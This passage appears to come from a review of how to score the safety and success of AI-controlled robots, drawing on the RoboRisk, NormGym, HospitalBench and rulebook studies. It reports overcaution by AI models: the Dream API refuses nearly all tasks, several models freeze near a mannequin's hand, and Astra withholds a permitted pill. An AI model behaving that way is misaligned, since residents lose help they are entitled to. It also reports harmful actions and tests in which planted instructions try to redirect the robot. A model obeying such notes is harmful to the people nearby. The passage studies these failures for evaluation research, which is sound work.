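| Method | Reward | Violations | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | **0.53** | 0.30 | −0.04 |
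| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.49 | **0.37** | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.31** |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

TRPO comes first at weights below 0.58, CPO between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above 0.79. The other two methods never come first. Readers can use these results without choosing an exact weight, as long as they have a view on which range is reasonable. The boundaries are approximate, since each method had only three training runs per task.

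The range of weights needs a justification too, because a table that stopped at 0.5 would show TRPO winning at every weight. The method also gets unwieldy with more measures. In steps of 0.1, there are 286 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among four measures and 92,378 ways to divide it among ten.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) recommends reporting a profile of separate measures instead of a sum, with results for each task, the number of runs and confidence intervals. One of its reasons comes from an index that combines 22 robot benchmarks into one rating per model. Of the 23 models that ranked in the top three on at least one benchmark, 13 ranked in the bottom half on another.

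The review also calls for a "harness card" with every result. The harness is the software that connects the AI model to the robot, and the card lists its version, what the robot could observe, whether the simulation paused while the model was computing, and how often people stepped in. These details can matter more than the choice between a profile and a total. On one benchmark of 42 tasks, researchers reported success rates for GPT-6 Astra from 22% to 85%, depending on the harness and the test conditions.

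## Harm first, joint success and other rules in between

Researchers who do not want to assign a full set of weights or simply list the results can use rules that settle only part of the comparison. These rules do not require deciding how much success would offset a given amount of harm, but each still involves a moral judgement.

### A harmful run stays harmful

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, present a benchmark called RoboRisk, in which a general-purpose AI model controls a robot arm at a table. It has 92 simulated tasks of five kinds:

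- In 29 tasks, the order itself is dangerous, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Refusing counts as success.
- In 21, the order is fine but the obvious way to carry it out isn't, because a laptop lies in the path of a full cup, for example.
- In 15, something unexpected happens partway, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket that the robot is about to fill. The robot should stop.
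- In 12, the scene contains a planted instruction, such as a note telling the robot to put a knife in somebody's hand.
- In 15, the robot has to remember an earlier step, for instance that the pan it is about to hand over has just been heated.

The researchers ran each task three times, for 276 runs per model. Each run is either harmful, a safe success, or safe but incomplete, and a person checked every label. Harm takes precedence, so if a robot carries a cup of milk over a power strip, the run counts as harmful even if the robot spills nothing and delivers the cup to the right basket. The harm rate and the safe success rate are the shares of runs in the first two classes.

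Zhu and colleagues also propose a safety layer that reviews a robot's actions before they are carried out. They report less harm with the layer for every model they tested it on. The table shows the models without it, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful | Safe success | Safe but incomplete | Harm rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 | 207 | 44 | 9.06% | 75.00% |
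| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 218 | 27 | 11.23% | 78.99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51 | 199 | 26 | 18.48% | 72.10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 169 | 64 | 43 | 61.23% | 23.19% |

Precedence rests on the moral judgement that nothing a robot achieves in a run makes up for harm in the same run. Few people would object when the harm is serious. But RoboRisk has only one class of harm, and it includes near misses, because the researchers thought that judging how close each run came to damage would be too subjective. An arm that is about to hit a person therefore gets the same label as an arm that bangs the tabletop. Separate classes for danger to people and danger to property would avoid this without requiring anyone to judge how near a miss was.

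### Gemini against Astra

Precedence sorts runs, but it doesn't rank robots. Gemini had fewer harmful runs and Astra had more safe successes, so neither dominates the other, and the exchange rate that the rule avoided within a run comes back when someone compares the totals. Suppose a safe success scores 1, an incomplete run 0 and a harmful run −k. The two scores are:

Astra: 218 − 31k

Gemini: 207 − 25k

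Gemini leads only if k is above 11/6, meaning that one harmful run outweighs about 1.8 safe successes. Most people would probably accept that weighting when the risk is a knife above a hand, but fewer would when it is a drink above a keyboard.

The two models differ in harm by only six runs out of 276. If they were equally harmful and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time. But the runs are not fully independent, since the 92 tasks are variations on 19 basic scenes.

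Gemini's lead on harm also comes entirely from the orders that a robot should refuse. Gemini caused harm in 2 of those 87 runs, and Astra in 10. Astra dominates on the other four kinds of task. In those 189 runs, it caused harm 21 times to Gemini's 23 and had 141 safe successes to Gemini's 122.

The overall harm rate is therefore also a weighted sum, with the number of tasks of each kind as the weights. If the five kinds counted equally, Gemini's lead on harm would shrink from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2, and Gemini would come first only if one harmful run counted for more than about 27 safe successes. The verdict depends heavily on how many dangerous orders the researchers wrote, which people at the care home would be unlikely to guess.

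### Plotting the front

Plotting harm against success, as Zhu and colleagues do, lets readers see the trade-off without fixing k. Gemini and Astra are on the Pareto front, while Sol and Luna are not, because Gemini and Astra each did better than them on both measures. The only moral assumptions in such a plot are that less harm is better and that more success is better.

A switched-off robot is a useful point to add. It would harm nobody, and under RoboRisk's rules it would get a safe success in each of the 87 runs with a dangerous order, because it wouldn't carry the order out. Its harm rate would be 0% and its safe success rate 31.5%, which would put it on the front. It would also dominate Luna, which seems fair because Luna caused harm in most of its runs.

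The switched-off robot scores 87 for any value of k, so it beats Gemini once k is above 120/25, or 4.8. Astra ranks first when k is below 1.8, Gemini when it is between 1.8 and 4.8, and the switched-off robot when it is above 4.8. For anyone who thinks one harmful run is worse than five safe successes, the best choice in situations like RoboRisk's is to leave all these robots off. This conclusion doesn't extend to every situation, because the researchers built these tasks around hazards and ordinary kitchen work presumably involves fewer.

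The care home still has to decide which point on the front to choose after seeing a plot. A plot can also look more exact than it is. Assuming the runs are independent, a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's harm rate runs from about 6% to 13%, and Astra's rate is well inside it. Drawing the intervals would show readers that the order of the two models might reverse if the test were repeated. With four or five measures, the results no longer fit on a single graph.

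### A ceiling on harm

The care home can settle on one robot by setting a limit on the harm rate and taking the most successful robot that stays under it. On the RoboRisk results, a limit of 12% selects Astra, a limit of 10% selects Gemini, and a limit of 5% leaves only the robot that is switched off. Anyone who sets the limit after seeing the table can therefore pick the winner, just as they could by setting weights.

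Under a limit, harm below the ceiling doesn't affect a robot's ranking, and no amount of success can make up for harm above it. Neither assumption is very plausible for injuries. With a ceiling of 10%, a robot that causes harm in 9.9% of runs ranks above one that causes harm in 0.1% if it completes just one more task. An overall ceiling also allows all the harm to fall on the same resident, so a home with 40 residents might want a ceiling for each of them.

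Then there is the question of whether a robot really meets the limit. If a robot causes no harm in n independent runs, its true harm rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Researchers who set a ceiling on the rate of harm should compare it with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the measured rate. After 39 runs without harm, the upper end is 7.4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without harm, and a single harmful run raises the number needed.

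### The robot that does nothing

Lexical priority is stricter. It ranks robots by harm alone and considers their success only to break ties, so no amount of help justifies any additional harm. This violates the continuity axiom, though a large enough weight on harm can produce the same ranking in a finite test. Its main practical problem is that a robot that ever causes harm cannot rank above one that is switched off.

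The Dream API, a commercial service that controls two-armed robots, comes close to being that robot. Zhu and colleagues tested it on an adapted set of 13 simulated tasks, so its results can't be compared directly with those in the table. It caused no harm in any of its 39 runs, and 11 of them (28.2%) were safe successes. In nine of these it didn't carry out a dangerous order, and in the other two it stopped after an unexpected event. A switched-off robot would have had nine safe successes. The Dream API completed none of the 24 runs that required it to finish something.

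Some of the service's caution was sensible, because it steered drinks around a laptop and a keyboard, although it then failed to deliver them. But after hearing that a man had a peanut allergy, it wouldn't put his plate on the placemat. A rule that strictly puts avoiding harm first would rank the service above a robot that completed every task but caused harm once.

Inaction can also cause harm. In some RoboRisk tasks, a relative asks the robot to put one pill into a drink and later asks for a second, which would exceed the limit. GPT-6 Astra declined the first, permitted pill in all 15 runs. Gemini was more helpful, but in one run it put several pills into a cup. Over all the memory tasks, Astra had no harmful runs and 30 safe successes, while Gemini had one harmful run and 36 safe successes. Astra therefore ranks higher under strict priority. RoboRisk labels a missed permitted dose as safe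 but incomplete, though a resident who misses her blood-pressure tablet every evening might not prefer Astra. If failing to help counts as harm, "harm first" gives a different ranking.

The physical version of the test shows how inaction can look like safety. Two of its 13 tasks require the robot to plan around a person's hand, moving a cleaver past it in one and placing a knife beside it in the other. In 36 simulated runs of similar tasks, Astra succeeded safely 30 times and caused harm three times. On the physical robot arm, where each task had one run, Astra, Sol, Gemini and Claude Opus 5.5 all declined both tasks without moving. The "person" was a mannequin, and when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once.

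Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious near people. Astra's harm rate on these tasks falls from 8% to zero, but the third class, safe but incomplete, rules out the conclusion that it handles knives better in reality. Someone who looked only at harm might draw that conclusion.

Over all 13 physical tasks, Astra and Gemini each caused harm twice, and Astra had nine safe successes to Gemini's eight. Strict priority therefore puts Astra first on the physical arm, whereas it puts Gemini first in simulation. Both rankings depend on only a few runs.

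That tie was possible because the test was so small. In a large test, two harm rates are almost never exactly equal, so success almost never affects the ranking. Treating small differences in harm as ties would let success count more often, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose two robots tie on harm if their harm rates are less than three percentage points apart.

| Robot | Harm rate | Success rate |
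|---|---|---|
| F | 5% | 60% |
| G | 7% | 70% |
| H | 9% | 80% |

G beats F because the two tie on harm and G scores higher on success. H beats G for the same reason. But F beats H, because H causes four points more harm. Sorting harm into fixed bands, such as 0% to 5% and 5% to 10%, prevents this cycle, but it separates a robot at 4.9% from one at 5.1%.

### Joint success

Joint success is the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task and broke no rule. RoboRisk's safe success rate is similar but counts harm instead of rule-breaking. Joint success contains information that separate rates for task completion and rule-breaking don't. Suppose two robots each complete 80 of 100 errands and break a rule on 20. The first breaks rules only on errands it fails, so its joint success is 80%. The second breaks them only on errands it completes, so its joint success is 60%, and it may be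 breaking rules to get its work done.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the measure to test whether AI agents can learn the unwritten rules of a place, as new staff at a care home must. An agent enters a simulated café, shop or post office where everyone else knows a hidden rule. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as leaving by one door or queueing in a zigzag, so the agent can't know them in advance. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step. The agent has 200 steps to work out the rule, then faces new episodes with two goals each, in which the shortest route always breaks the rule.

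Task success is the share of goals reached. Joint success requires both goals and no violations.

| Agent | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rule in its instructions | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Planner that ignores the rule | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places between the two columns, so which looks better depends on the measure. The last two rows help explain the others by showing that the tasks are easy for anyone who ignores the rule and that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly obeys a rule it knows. Its main difficulty is therefore finding out what the rule is. Li and colleagues found that the models learned mainly from their own red crosses and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. The best human performance for each rule averaged 88%.

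A low joint score can come from failing the task or breaking the rule, and comparing the two columns partly separates these causes. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, so it must have reached both goals in at least 91.4% of episodes. It therefore finished the task but broke the rule in at least 36% of episodes. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at least 56%.

Joint success rests on the moral judgement that a single breach cancels everything the robot achieved. An agent that breaks the rule once early on and then behaves perfectly scores 0, the same as one that breaks it at every step. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent has learned a rule but a poor way to measure how badly it treated people, and in NormGym breaking the rule hurts nobody.

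Joint success also becomes harder to achieve as episodes get longer. A robot with a 1% chance of a minor breach in each minute completes a ten-minute episode without a breach 90% of the time, but a 100-minute episode only 37% of the time. Joint success rates from studies with different episode lengths are therefore not comparable.

### One failure ends the chore

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated robot on ten long chores, such as counting surgical instruments or pushing an infusion pole to a bed. Each chore has five linked sub-tasks, and the run ends at the first one the robot fails. The researchers define 36 harm events, including moving too close to a person, leaving a fridge door open and laying out the wrong scissors, and any of them fails the sub-task.

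One of these definitions solves a problem from the navigation studies, which penalised the robot when a pedestrian walked up and harassed it. In HospitalBench, the robot fails for closing in on someone only if its own movement narrows a gap of less than 30 centimetres. If the person walks up to the robot, the program records the person as the cause. Some sub-tasks add a stricter test that requires a gap of at least 30 centimetres, whoever moved.

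The first results cover 15 of 60 planned runs, with three AI models on three chores. Two runs passed all five sub-tasks, and the other 13 failed for very different reasons. Two robots took the forceps that the surgeon wanted to keep. Three left an infusion pole more than half a metre from its mark. One failed three tests, for a box, the position of a cart and the distance to a person. Jena and colleagues have not yet tabulated the harm events, so readers can't tell which runs were harmful and which were merely unsuccessful. Recording harm as its own class, as RoboRisk does, would show the difference without changing the pass rule.

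Ending the run at the first failure can also make bad robots look less harmful than they are, because a robot that fails the second sub-task never reaches the last three, where it might have driven into someone. The robots attempted only 44 of the 75 sub-tasks in the 15 runs, so any harm rate should divide by 44.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebook, a set of rules in which some have priority over others and some pairs are left unranked. Engineers at the car company nuTonomy developed it to specify what an automated car should do, and evaluators can also use it to compare outcomes. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority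 rule it violates less.

In one of their examples, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle has the highest priority, a short path has the lowest, and lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Then path a is the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but the rulebook does not rank b against c or d. If somebody then ranks lane keeping above clearance, b comes first, and if they rank clearance above lane keeping, c does.

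A rulebook with no priorities gives the same verdicts as Pareto dominance, and one that ranks every rule above or below every other gives lexical priority. Most useful rulebooks are in between. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which extends the method to uncertain outcomes, treats weighted sums as the case where all rules have equal rank. But equal rank alone gives only Pareto dominance, and a weighted sum also needs weights.

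Censi and colleagues prove that users can add a priority, merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum or put a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference the rulebook already contains. This would suit published evaluations, because researchers could rank robots by the few priorities that nearly everyone accepts, and a hospital and a care home could each add their own without reversing the shared preferences.

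In a rulebook, a small breach also counts less than a serious one, because the rules measure how large each breach is. A yes-or-no rule for a 45 km/h speed limit gives the same penalty to a car that does 46 for two seconds and a car that does 90 for a minute. If the penalty is the number of seconds above the limit multiplied by the largest excess in km/h, the first car gets 2 and the second gets 2,700.

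Leaving two rules unranked, though, ignores how much the options differ. The manager who was torn between a robot with bedroom cameras and a slower one without them could leave privacy and waiting time unranked, but then she couldn't use the rulebook to conclude that saving one second doesn't justify a camera in every bedroom. She could conclude this using the set of utilities that valued privacy at 10 to 30 minutes of waiting.

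A strict priority in a rulebook can also produce very bad outcomes. Censi and colleagues ran their planner in a situation where a crash was unavoidable. When it treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed. If fault strictly outranks severity, the planner will choose a faster impact, however much faster, to avoid being at fault, which may protect the manufacturer from liability at the expense of the passengers' safety.

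The company's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They ranked human safety first and considered every other priority open to discussion. They argue that national regulations should set the important priorities after a public debate, and that engineers should not choose them.

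### Testing cars against 19 rules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turns rulebooks into a driving benchmark with 19 rules in groups. Safety-critical rules come first, then staying on the correct part of the road, and comfort comes near the end. The researchers compared the rankings this order produced with people's preferences between pairs of simulated drives, and the two agreed in about 81% of cases. A typical individual agreed with the overall preference only slightly more often, about 84% of the time.

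When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep its distance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The verdicts also depended on how the rules were measured. Requiring only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road changed 69 verdicts, with the same priorities.

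Chang and colleagues then used a program that searches for situations in which a car fails. In near-accidents involving only vehicles, a hand-written driving program broke at least one rule in 99.3% of runs, and a program trained with PPO did so in 96.5%. Since making progress is one of the 19 rules, their joint success would be 0.7% and 3.5%. With so many rules, joint success is too low to tell us much about either program. A score that takes the rules' priorities into account separates them clearly. The hand-written program averaged 0.470 and the trained one 0.252, where 1 means breaking every rule.

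This score weights each broken rule by 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In a small rulebook with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together, so the priority holds within a run.

The priority given to collisions within a run doesn't hold across runs. Suppose one car has a collision, which carries an 8-point penalty, in one run out of ten and is otherwise perfect. Its average penalty is 0.8. Another car never hits anything but passes slightly too close to other vehicles in every run, with a 1-point penalty each time. Its average is 1.0, so the car that crashes has the better score. Researchers who want collisions to come first when they compare cars, as well as within a run, have to compare the number of collisions before they average anything.
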